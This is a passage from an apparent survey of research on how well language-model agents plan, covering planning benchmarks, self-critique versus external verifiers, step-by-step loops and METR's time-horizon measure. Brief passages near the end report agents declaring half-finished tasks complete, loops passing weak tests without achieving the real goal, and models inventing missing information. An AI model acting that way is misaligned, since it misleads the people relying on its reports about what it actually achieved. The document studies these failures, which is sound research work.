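In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a much wider gap in favor of a language model. They gave GPT-5.2 and two classical planners up to 300 seconds for each of 48 problems of increasing size in Blocksworld and 48 in Grippers, where a robot with two grippers carries objects between rooms.

| Solver | Blocksworld | Grippers | Average time, Blocksworld |
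|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 102 seconds |
| OPTIC | 22 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 101 seconds |
| Fast Downward | 13 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 218 seconds |

Fan and colleagues chose problems meant to be hard for the classical planners, and the time limit was a sixth of the one Corrêa and colleagues allowed. Both domains have a simple general method in their standard form. In Grippers, for example, the robot can deliver the objects one by one. Larger problems are much harder for a search program than for a model that already knows the method. The result therefore shows that GPT-5.2 could produce long valid plans in two familiar domains, but it is weaker evidence about domains without an easy method.

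The rest of the study shows that a small model can learn to plan in a fixed set of domains. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 problems in each of four domains, with added safety rules such as a required stacking order. The model learned first from correct plans, then from a checking program's scores of its own plans. Its success rate on new problems rose from 0–2% to 88–100%.

The untrained model failed mostly by writing plans in the wrong format or with impossible actions, so some of what it learned in training was notation and the basic rules of each domain. The test problems came from the same four domains as the training problems, so the scores don't measure how well the model would plan in a new domain. A developer whose loop does the same kind of job every day may not need it to.

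### Two planning abilities

A single success rate can combine several abilities. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them using ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions about planning problems in 13 domains. Each question tests one part of planning rather than requiring a complete plan. Six of the eight question types matter most here. The table illustrates these six with the three-block problem, in which C starts on A, and gives the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B with thinking switched on.

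| Question | A correct answer for the three-block problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions are possible now? | Unstack C from A; pick up B | 39.2% |
| What does this action change? | Unstacking C clears A and puts C in the hand | 76.2% |
| Where does this plan first go wrong? | At step 1, if it starts by picking up A | 93.1% |
| Which fact can never become true? | C is on C | 56.9% |
| Which fact must every valid plan make true on the way? | Nothing is on A | 53.8% |
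| Which action can never become possible? | Stack C on C | 6.9% |

The first three questions are about a single state or a given sequence of actions, so a model can answer them by applying the rules one step at a time. The last three are about everything that could happen later. To be sure that a fact can never become true, for example, the model has to rule out every sequence of actions that might lead to it.

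#### The two-factor model

Huang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing, which infers hidden abilities from patterns of right and wrong answers. They gave each model an ability θ₁ and a second ability θ₂, and gave each question a difficulty *b*₁ and *b*₂ on the same two scales. The probability of a correct answer is then

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

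The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when ability equals difficulty, and more when ability is higher.

Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If a model has a 95% chance of handling the first part of a question and a 10% chance of handling the second, it answers correctly 9.5% of the time. Making it perfect at the first part raises this only to 10%.

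This version fitted the answers better than a version with one ability, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. It also predicted slightly more of the answers left out of the fitting, 86.1% compared with 84.7%. A version with two abilities that could compensate for each other predicted those answers no better than the one-ability version. The evidence for two abilities therefore comes more from how they respond to changes in the model.

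Local judgment improved strongly with model size. Huang and colleagues estimated an effect of +4.34 for each unit increase in the logarithm of the number of parameters. The estimate for judging what is reachable was only +0.07. Thinking before answering added 1.81 to local judgment and subtracted 0.39 from judgment of what is reachable.

They also ran the models inside a coding agent, a small self-prompting loop that kept files of the states it had visited, the dead ends it had found and the answers it was considering. The loop raised Qwen3.5-27B's overall accuracy from 47.8% to 53.6%, but thinking within a single call raised it to 62.0%. On the quarter of questions that depended most on reachability, the loop got 1% right.

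#### What happens when the model gets the answer's raw material

To test their interpretation, Huang and colleagues had a program work out which facts were reachable and put the complete list in the prompt. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy at naming a fact that can never become true rose from about 55% to 70%. With only about half of the list, accuracy fell to 37%, probably because the model assumed that facts missing from the list were unreachable. Irrelevant text of the same length did not change accuracy.

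The model's accuracy fell to 35% when it had to produce the list itself by writing a program, mainly because its programs described the problem wrongly or searched it incorrectly.

The complete list didn't help with everything. Accuracy at finding facts that every plan must make true stayed about the same, at 52%. Accuracy at naming an action that can never become possible rose only from 7% to 10%, although the model now had information about which actions were possible and mostly had to find one that was missing. So difficulty in listing what is reachable can't be the only reason these questions are hard.

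The models also did much better when they could choose from options. When they had to name an action that can never become possible, only about 3% of their answers were right. With four options to choose from, 69% were right, against 25% for guessing. In one failure, on a problem with trucks and airplanes, a model named a flight between two airports that was possible from the start, because it failed to keep track of which places were airports. A correct answer would have been unloading an airplane at a place without an airport. A scaffold that listed candidate actions for the model to judge would avoid part of this difficulty.

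All the models in the study were open, and the largest had 27 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that larger or differently trained models might judge reachability much better.

### Counting moves in a corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) uses about the simplest planning problem possible, a Sokoban puzzle in a straight corridor with the player at one end, a goal at the other and a single box between them. The only solution is to keep moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal. The model never has to choose between useful actions, but it has to write the right number of moves.

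The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b did reasonably well on short ones, but their accuracy fell sharply when the solution took more than about 25 to 30 moves. They almost always failed on long corridors. Monti and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the shortest solution exactly.

Most of the errors were miscounts. The models read the corridor as a row or column of identical characters, which language models are known to count poorly. Some answers moved the player onto the goal as if the box weren't there. On long corridors, the models often repeated the same reasoning until they reached the output limit.

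Giving GPT-5-mini a classical planner helped only modestly. The model had to describe the corridor in PDDL, and the planner then found the moves. In 320 runs, only seven descriptions contained syntax errors. Many of the others described a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner returned a correct solution for that corridor instead of the actual one. The Qwen model that wrote its own search programs failed in much the same way.

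In the January 2026 preprint, Monti and colleagues interpreted the decline as a sign of a basic limit on planning ahead. In the abstract of the published version, they instead attributed it to errors that accumulate when a model writes its answer in one pass, along with weak counting and state tracking. This fits the evidence better, because the corridor requires almost no planning. It also explains how GPT-5 could solve 15 real Sokoban problems in tests by Corrêa and colleagues. Those problems were written in PDDL, which gives every square its own name, so the model didn't have to count characters to locate the boxes.

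### One, two and three actions ahead

Most loops work with tools and ordinary language, not blocks. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models plan tool use in 22 areas from text, images or video. In one part, the model receives the record of a half-finished task and must predict the next one, two or three actions. A language model judges whether those actions are sound, which is less reliable than checking a formal plan.

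Every model got worse when it had to predict more actions. The figures in brackets are what we would expect if each action had the same chance of being right as when the model predicts only one, independently of the others.

| Model | One action | Two actions | Three actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 77.7% (76.3%) | 67.3% (66.6%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.3% | 83.7% (74.5%) | 70.3% (64.3%) |
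| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.0% | 81.3% (75.7%) | 63.7% (65.9%) |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 59.0% (54.3%) | 40.0% (40.0%) |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 68.7% | 47.3% (47.2%) | 32.7% (32.4%) |

For most of these models, scores fall over three actions by almost exactly as much as independent errors would produce. The scores show little sign that the later actions are harder, although they should be, since the model has to choose them without seeing the result of the first. A decline from one action to three therefore isn't, by itself, evidence that a model is bad at looking ahead.

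The pattern doesn't extend to complete plans. GPT-5's complete plans were sound 74.5% of the time. Many of the benchmark's tasks took around 12 steps, and at 87.3% per step it would get 12 in a row right only about 20% of the time. The two kinds of score are hard to compare directly because the requests for complete plans were rewritten to give all the necessary information at the start, and the judge assessed whether the plan as a whole would work.

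Complete plans do separate strong models from weak ones much more clearly:

| Model | Next one to three actions | Complete plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 49.6% | 10.7% |

GPT-4o could often choose a sensible next action but seldom wrote a sound plan for the whole task. Its plans commonly broke a stated constraint, put steps in an illogical order or left out part of the task. A loop built on such a model would look competent at most moments but usually miss its goal, unless the scaffold or a person supplied the overall plan.

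Strong models planned worse when the list of tools included irrelevant ones. When Sun and colleagues added between two and ten irrelevant tools, GPT-5's score for complete plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, while its score for the next actions alone fell only from 85.3% to 78.7%. A complete plan requires many choices of tool, which gives the model more chances to pick a wrong one. Keeping the list short makes planning easier without changing the model.

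Writing a plan before acting helped somewhat in two simulated environments for tool use. Three models attempted 200 tasks in each, once directly and once after writing a plan. Writing a plan raised the score in five of the six comparisons, usually by a small amount. The largest gain was for Qwen3-VL-235B on simulated customer service, from 0.47 to 0.58.

### Which ability a loop needs most

Differences between the models explain some of the disagreement among these studies. The model that outscored the classical planners was among the strongest available, while the evidence for a lasting weakness in judging reachability comes from models with at most 27 billion parameters. Abilities can also appear quickly between generations. GPT-4.1 solved none of the problems with random names, while GPT-5 solved 152. But neither study gave the same model both kinds of test, so we don't know how Gemini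 3.1 Pro would answer questions about reachability.

The tasks also differ, because a model can find a valid plan without being able to identify what is reachable if it knows a method that avoids dead ends. In the competition's version of Spanner, the agent can't walk back, so leaving a needed spanner behind makes the goal impossible. Picking up every spanner on the way avoids this, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved all 45 problems. Sokoban has no equally simple rule. A box pushed into the wrong corner can never come out, and the player may not notice the mistake until many moves later. Each model solved only 15 of the Sokoban problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

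Gemini also trailed Scorpion Maidu on elevator problems, where no move does lasting harm, so traps like these aren't the whole explanation. Plans for elevator problems can be more than a thousand actions long, so errors in execution may explain the gap there.

A loop that chooses one action at a time uses both abilities. ACPBench-Hard includes a question of this kind, which asks for the next action toward the goal. Huang and colleagues found that it drew on both abilities without depending heavily on either. The scaffold can take over much of the local judgment by rejecting impossible actions, running possible ones, and reporting the new state, so the model doesn't have to work out the effects in advance.

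An ordinary scaffold can't determine whether the goal is still reachable. That requires a search through possible futures, and outside formal problems nobody has listed the states and actions to search. Judging whether the goal is still reachable is the ability a loop most needs from the model itself, though how much it needs depends on the task. In the three-block problem, stacking B on C too early adds only four actions, because the loop can take the tower apart again. But if an agent deletes the only copy of a file it needs later, further calls can't bring the file back.

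## Noticing mistakes and changing the plan

A planner that writes out every action in advance has to predict what each one will do. A loop that receives the result of each action needs less foresight, because it can work around problems it didn't predict. In the three-block problem, a loop that stacks B on C too early can take the tower apart and still reach the goal.

In exchange, the loop has to notice that something has gone wrong and find a repair. The mistake also has to be reversible.

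### How catching errors lengthens the horizon

The earlier formula for horizon length assumed that the model never corrects itself. Now let *d* be the share of errors that the loop catches and repairs. A model with step accuracy *p* makes an error on a share 1 − *p* of its steps, and a share 1 − *d* of those errors remains. The remaining error per step is therefore (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), and the horizon becomes

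*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)).

If a model gets 99% of steps right and catches 90% of its errors, the remaining error rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per step. It can then take about 693 steps before its chance of success falls to 50%, compared with about 69 if it catches no errors.

| Share of errors caught and repaired | Horizon at 90% step accuracy | Horizon at 99% step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
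| None | 7 | 69 |
| 50% | 14 | 138 |
| 90% | 69 | 693 |
| 99% | 693 | 6,931 |

These figures are illustrative, not measured. They depend most on the assumption that the loop can undo its errors. If one error in five does permanent damage, then at 99% accuracy even a perfect checker leaves an error rate of 0.2% per step, and the horizon can't exceed 346 steps.

The calculation also assumes that every repair works, that the checker never rejects a correct step, that the loop catches each error before later steps build on it, and that all errors are equally easy to catch. The last assumption is doubtful when a model checks its own work, because whatever made it misread a position the first time may cause the same mistake again.

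How much planning a repair takes depends on what went wrong. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, separates local defects, such as a wrong formula, from changes in something the plan relied on. The loop can fix a formula immediately and check it again. If a prerequisite has changed, the loop has to revise the plan and recheck the results that depended on that prerequisite, which can take as much planning as the original task.

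### Models as judges of their own plans

Checking a plan should be easier than finding one, because the checker can apply the rules to one action at a time without looking ahead. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which had also worked on PlanBench, tested whether GPT-4 could check plans.

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati had GPT-4 write plans for 100 Blocksworld problems. A separate call to GPT-4 judged each plan and described any faults, and the loop continued until the judge approved a plan or 15 rounds had passed. The loop produced 55 valid plans, compared with 40 from single attempts. When VAL, a program that checks plans against formal rules, replaced GPT-4 as the judge, the loop produced 88.

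Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, added three tasks: Blocksworld with disguised names, graph coloring (coloring points so that no two connected points share a color), and the Game of 24 (combining four numbers with arithmetic to make 24). The table shows the percentage of 100 problems solved. In the last column, the scaffold sent GPT-4 the same prompt up to 15 times without feedback and kept the first answer the external verifier accepted.

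| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as judge | External verifier, naming the first error | External verifier, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

Self-critique made GPT-4 worse on every task except plain Blocksworld, while an external verifier helped on all four tasks. On graph coloring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers, so the self-critique loop discarded good solutions and ended with worse ones. On disguised Blocksworld, it rejected 100 of 103 valid plans.

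On plain Blocksworld, GPT-4 was a better judge, but it still approved 19% of invalid plans. If every plan it proposes for a problem is invalid and its verdicts are independent, the chance that it approves at least one in 15 rounds is 1 − 0.81¹⁵, or about 96%. This helps explain why the judge in the 2023 experiment approved 38 of the 45 invalid plans that its loop ended with.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having enough guesses and a reliable judge, and that the content of the feedback matters little. The results for graph coloring and disguised Blocksworld fit this conclusion. But in plain Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems when it was told only that its plan was wrong, and 87% when it was also told which action failed first.

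A reliable verifier greatly reduces the planning ability a model needs, because the model only has to propose a valid plan occasionally. If each attempt is independent and has a 10% chance of being valid, 15 attempts will include a valid plan 79% of the time, compared with only 7% if the chance is 0.5%. The verifier can't make up for a model that almost never proposes a valid plan, as is roughly the case for GPT-4 on the disguised problems.

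### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, turned these findings into a general design. The loop works as follows:

1. The model proposes a complete plan.
2. A set of critics checks it. "Hard" critics test correctness, for example by running VAL or a simulator. "Soft" critics judge matters such as style, and may themselves be language models.
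3. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
4. The loop returns a plan only when every hard critic accepts it.

People help write the formal rules once for each kind of problem, and they clarify each request. They don't take part in the repeated prompting, because a person who keeps asking for corrections may steer the model to the answer without realizing it.

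With VAL as the critic, the success rate in Blocksworld rose to 82% within 15 rounds. It reached 70% in Logistics, where trucks and airplanes deliver packages, but only about 10% in disguised Blocksworld. On a travel-planning test, GPT-3.5 Turbo had succeeded 0.7% of the time with the best existing methods. Critics raised that rate about sixfold within ten rounds.

Any plan such a loop produces is valid according to the critics' rules, but the loop isn't guaranteed to produce one. The rules also have to describe the real task. A verifier using one of the faulty Sokoban descriptions discussed earlier, for example, would have accepted a plan for the wrong corridor.

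Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that many reports of planning ability come from forgiving tasks, which have only one subgoal or let the agent recover from any mistake. Success on such tasks is weak evidence that a model can plan. But forgiving tasks also require less planning, which is useful for someone building a loop to know.

### Self-checking with better instructions

Later work found that self-critique can help a great deal if the model checks carefully enough. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, used Gemini 1.5 Pro both to write plans and to judge them, with no external verifier. They instructed the model to judge a plan by looking up each action's preconditions, deciding whether they held, and writing out the resulting state.

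On 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, this raised success from 49.8% to 85.5%. Taking a majority vote among five judgments raised it to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% that the same loop reached with an external verifier. In a separate experiment with three to seven blocks, Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the judging prompt one after another:

| Judging prompt | Success with the first plan | Success after ten rounds of critique |
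|---|---|---|
| Rules of the domain and a three-step procedure for each action | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Without the rules or the procedure | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Also without the instruction to verify each action | 56.1% | 57.5% |

The last version still asked for step-by-step reasoning about the plan, but it produced almost no improvement. Much of the benefit therefore came from making the model follow a fixed procedure to check the plan. Models are generally better at following a procedure than at finding a plan. The earlier studies used a different model and let it choose how to check, so the instructions may explain only part of the disagreement.

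The most common remaining error was approving an invalid plan. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5%, reaching about the same level as Gemini, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve on Blocksworld. On disguised problems, self-critique with voting raised Gemini's success from 22.3% to 37.8%. An external verifier did no better, so the difficulty there was proposing valid plans rather than recognizing them.

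Reasoning models can do this kind of checking in their chain of thought, so a separate round of self-critique may add less. In the tests described earlier, Qwen3.5-27B was already good at finding the first mistake in a plan. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much better at finding and correcting errors in their own reasoning after training to verify their solutions.

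External checks help these models too. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that adding external verifiers to OpenAI's o1 models further improved their results and guaranteed that any plan the system returned was correct. The July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues still lists among the field's main findings that models don't reliably correct themselves without outside evidence.

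### Planning ahead compared with acting step by step

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models plan better in a loop where they can observe their surroundings than in a single attempt where they can't. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary English, each with a hidden PDDL model that determines whether each action is possible and whether the goal has been met. The tasks came from Blocksworld, Gripper (carrying balls between rooms), Logistics, and two new domains about assigning traffic to servers and patients to hospital beds. Forty tasks were solvable, with shortest plans of 2 to 63 actions, and ten were impossible.

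In one set of tests, the models wrote a complete plan in advance. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared six ways of prompting them:

- Direct prompting asks for the plan straight away.
- Chain-of-thought prompting asks for reasoning first.
- Plan-and-Solve asks for a sketch of the subgoals first.
- Step-Back asks for a list of constraints first.
- Self-Refine has the model correct its draft, but only for formal faults such as wrong names.
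- Tree of Thoughts extends several partial plans, scores them and keeps the best.

In the other set, the models acted one step at a time through tools. They could check the current state at any time, but an impossible action ended the attempt. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested the basic ReAct loop and two extensions. Reflexion added a memory of lessons from badly formed tool calls, and Critic added a second model call to review each proposed action.

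The table shows the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each model completed.

| Model | Complete plan, direct prompt | Complete plan, best prompt | One step at a time, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 77.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0 | 65.0 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5 | 27.5 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 25.0 | 12.5 |

Every model did worse when working one step at a time, and neither Reflexion nor Critic beat ReAct for any of them. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt or loop. Chain of thought gave GPT-4o the best result, but with only 40 tasks, none of the differences between prompts was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as much text as direct prompting and lowered success for three of the four models.

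#### Why a loop need never do worse

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues proved that acting step by step can always match planning in advance, given enough tool calls. Take any method that writes a complete plan from the task description. The following loop does at least as well:

1. Request the task overview, the list of objects, the list of actions and the current state. Together, these four calls provide everything in the description.
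2. Run the planning method on that information before taking any action.
3. Carry out the resulting plan one action at a time, then submit. If the method declares the task impossible, submit that answer instead.

The environment starts in the same state as the formal model and always responds to an action in the same way. So if the written plan is valid, the loop can carry out each action in turn, and the goal holds at the end. If the plan is invalid, the planning method has already failed, so the loop can't do worse.

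For a plan of *n* actions, the loop needs *n* + 5 tool calls: four to gather information, *n* to act and one to submit. The scaffold allowed three calls for each action in the shortest plan, and at least 20 in total. A six-action task would need 11 of its 20 calls, and every successful plan in the experiment would have fitted within the limit.

The proof shows that such a loop exists, but not that a model will behave this way when a scaffold asks it for one action at a time. It does rule out the environment as the cause of the drop from 77.5% to 40%. The drop must come from how the scaffold presents the task, what the model looks at, or when it commits to an action.

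#### Acting without looking

The models looked at the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. In 58% of the attempts that included any action, they never looked at it. About two-thirds of attempts on solvable tasks ended with an impossible action.

The lack of checking explains why the models gained little from being able to observe the state, but not why they did worse than models that couldn't observe it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the more likely cause is that the models committed to each action before they had a complete plan. The critic didn't fix this, because it was the same model reading the same record and it couldn't observe the state.

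The results are weak evidence of how current loops would perform. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose older models without reasoning training because most of the prompts and loops were designed for such models. The comparison by Corrêa and colleagues shows how much planning ability has improved since those models.

Ending the attempt after one impossible action also kept the loop from recovering from mistakes, which is its main advantage. That rule suits a hospital or a live server better than a kitchen simulator. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a failed action didn't end the attempt, and choosing one action at a time worked better than writing several in advance.

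Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend using a validator to block impossible actions before they take effect. Each such action would then produce a message that the loop could respond to, rather than a fatal error. They didn't test whether the models would recover after such a message.

### When every step is legal

*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested a loop that let the model recover from mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 180 seconds for each of 102 Blocksworld problems from planning competitions. It took one action at a time in a simulator, which reported whether the action was possible, the new state, and whether the goal had been reached. The model could also list the possible actions or start over.

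For comparison, the same model wrote complete plans. If a separate program found a plan invalid, the scaffold sent the original prompt again without explaining the fault.

| Method | Problems solved | Text processed per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Complete plans, with retries | 65 of 102 (63.7%) | 44,705 tokens |
| One action at a time | 68 of 102 (66.7%) | 254,796 tokens |

The loop solved only three more problems and processed 5.7 times as much text for each solution. Göbel and colleagues ran each method once, so a three-problem difference could easily be due to chance. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved 87 problems within the same time limit.

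Both conditions included feedback, because a reliable external judge checked the complete plans too. Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4 can achieve a lot by guessing repeatedly with such a judge. The experiment therefore shows how little Haiku gained from also seeing each state.

Göbel and colleagues think the reason is that the simulator's feedback contained no information about progress. In the three-block problem, the simulator would report success for picking up B and for stacking it on C, although both actions lead away from the goal. To recognize that they do, the model needs the same judgment it needed to choose a good action.

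A proposed experiment would test this explanation directly by adding an estimate of the distance to the goal to each message. Without that experiment, the explanation remains plausible, and it covers only one small model on one kind of problem.

### Why tests and compilers help more

Göbel and colleagues contrast their simulator with the tools available to coding agents. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the programming language's rules and usually reports where the fault is. A failing test shows that the program doesn't do something it should. Both checks are independent of the model's own evaluation of its work.

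Tests can also give a rough measure of progress. If a program passes nine of its twelve required tests, the three failures identify the kinds of behavior that still need work. If a change breaks a test that used to pass, the failure shows that one subgoal has interfered with another, as in the Sussman anomaly. Programmers also normally keep earlier versions of their code, so the loop can undo a bad change. Coding therefore comes close to meeting the assumptions behind the error-recovery calculation, which helps explain why loops have done so well on large coding projects.

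A loop can pass its tests without achieving its real goal. Chen and colleagues report that weak tests or leaked training data account for a substantial share of the successes on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from GitHub. The number of passing tests can also overstate progress, because fixing the last failure may require redesigning the whole program.

### Recognizing an impossible goal

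Some goals have no valid plan, and a loop that doesn't detect this can keep trying until it runs out of money or does damage. Detecting that no plan exists can be harder than finding one, because the model has to rule out every possible sequence of actions.

Sometimes the goal contradicts itself, such as a tower with A on B, B on C and C on A. In other cases the model has to compare the goal with the available means. For example, a package can't reach an address across town if the city has no truck.

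Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 Blocksworld problems impossible by adding one extra condition to each goal. The reasoning model o1-preview correctly identified 27% of them. For another 19% it returned an empty plan without explanation, and for the remaining 54% it wrote a full plan that couldn't work. When the problems used random names, it identified only 16% of the impossible ones and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Earlier models had almost never called any problem impossible.

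The older models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested behaved in much the same way. They recognized an impossible task in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). When the models answered without acting, more than half of their correct answers came from a single task, in which the robot had no usable gripper. When they acted step by step and missed that a task was impossible, about nine in ten attempts ended with an impossible action. The models falsely claimed that no plan existed in only one of 1,440 attempts on solvable tasks.

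Claude Haiku 4.5 made the opposite mistake in six of the 102 Blocksworld problems, where its loop stopped early because the model classified the problem as unsolvable. Haiku had found valid plans for four of those six when it wrote complete plans. The other two almost certainly had solutions too, since moving every block to the table and then stacking them from the bottom up works for any goal that isn't self-contradictory.

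Newer models are better at noticing problems, but unevenly. In the tool-use tests of Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 was the most reliable at recognizing tasks that it couldn't complete. Models noticed explicit contradictions in their instructions far more often than missing information, which they tended to make up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly when a required tool was missing, and the Gemini models did poorly when an image was missing. A scaffold can help by checking in advance that the necessary files, tools and permissions exist, which requires no planning by the model.

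### When to stop

A loop also has to detect when the task is complete. According to Chen and colleagues, one typical failure of agents on long tasks is declaring a half-finished job done. In the experiments by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, GPT-4o in the Reflexion loop took only possible actions in 55% of its attempts on solvable tasks but completed the task in only 35%, so it failed in a fifth of the attempts without trying an impossible action.

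Continuing for too long is also wasteful, since extra attempts soon help less. When Haiku wrote complete plans, it made a median of two attempts on the problems it solved and 15 on those where time ran out. Bohnet and colleagues found that much of the improvement from self-critique came in the first round. Limiting the number of attempts therefore loses relatively few solutions, but the limit shouldn't be so low that checking uses it all up. In the Critic loop, every rejected proposal counted toward the limit, and 15% of attempts on solvable tasks ran out of calls, compared with 0.6% for ReAct.

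If the scaffold can test the goal directly, it can end the loop at the right moment without prompting the model. No such test exists for a goal such as "write a convincing report", so the decision to stop depends on the model's evaluation of its own work. If the model wrongly approves that work, the loop ends before anything can correct the mistake.

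## Long tasks in practice

Most of the experiments described so far used puzzles or simulators, in which a program can check every action. Loops built on current models also do real work, including software tasks that would take a skilled person about a week. On one test, the best model does at least as well as paid freelancers on four projects in ten. How much planning these results required of the model depends on who supplied the plan, because people often set the goal, divide up the work or correct the loop along the way.

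### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It introduced this measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it, not the time the model takes. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The current procedure, from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has three steps:

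1. Contractors with about five years of relevant experience attempt each task, usually with the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. A scaffold runs the model on each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

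The curve uses the logarithm of the time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. If *t* is the length of the task, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance of success, (*t*/*h*)ᵇ must equal 1/4. With *h* = 12 hours and *b* = 0.6, that happens when *t* is 71 minutes. On the same curve, the model has a 66% chance on a four-hour task and a 30% chance on a 48-hour one.

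METR gives the agent a goal, tools and a clear test of success, but no plan. Its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they must be hard to split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only given what the agent has already tried. Such a task requires a lot of replanning, but the agent doesn't need to plan the whole task at the start.

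### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the minutes measured in human time. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. The success rate is then

P(success) = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*),

which is the earlier formula *p*ᵗ with time in place of steps. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. The 80% horizon would always be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. With a 12-hour horizon, a model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes.

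If Ord's model is right, long tasks are harder only because they offer more chances to fail, and they don't require better planning. Ord found that the curve fitted METR's early data on models fairly well. The success rates of METR's human contractors fell more slowly as tasks got longer, and he suggested that the contractors might be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

Later results fit a constant hazard less well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons from METR's data file. The last column below shows what each 50% horizon would imply under a constant hazard.

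| Model | 50% horizon in hours (95% interval) | 80% horizon in minutes (95% interval) | 80% horizon with constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 49 (21–105) | 95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 66 (32–132) | 114 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 70 (27–170) | 232 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 (3.9–11.6) | 90 (52–159) | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 (3.1–12.8) | 54 (24–109) | 110 |
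| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 (8.5–55.1) | 186 (96–402) | 336 |

All six measured 80% horizons are shorter than the prediction, though for four of the models the prediction lies inside the interval. The results aren't independent, because all six models attempted the same tasks, but they all suggest that models fail more often on short tasks and less often on very long ones than they would under a constant hazard.

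Differences between tasks could make the overall hazard fall over time even if the hazard is constant for each task. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of failing in each hour on half of its tasks and never fails on the other half. In the first hour, it fails on 25% of all tasks. After four hours, nearly all the tasks still running are from the half it never fails on, so in the fifth hour it fails on only about 3% of them.

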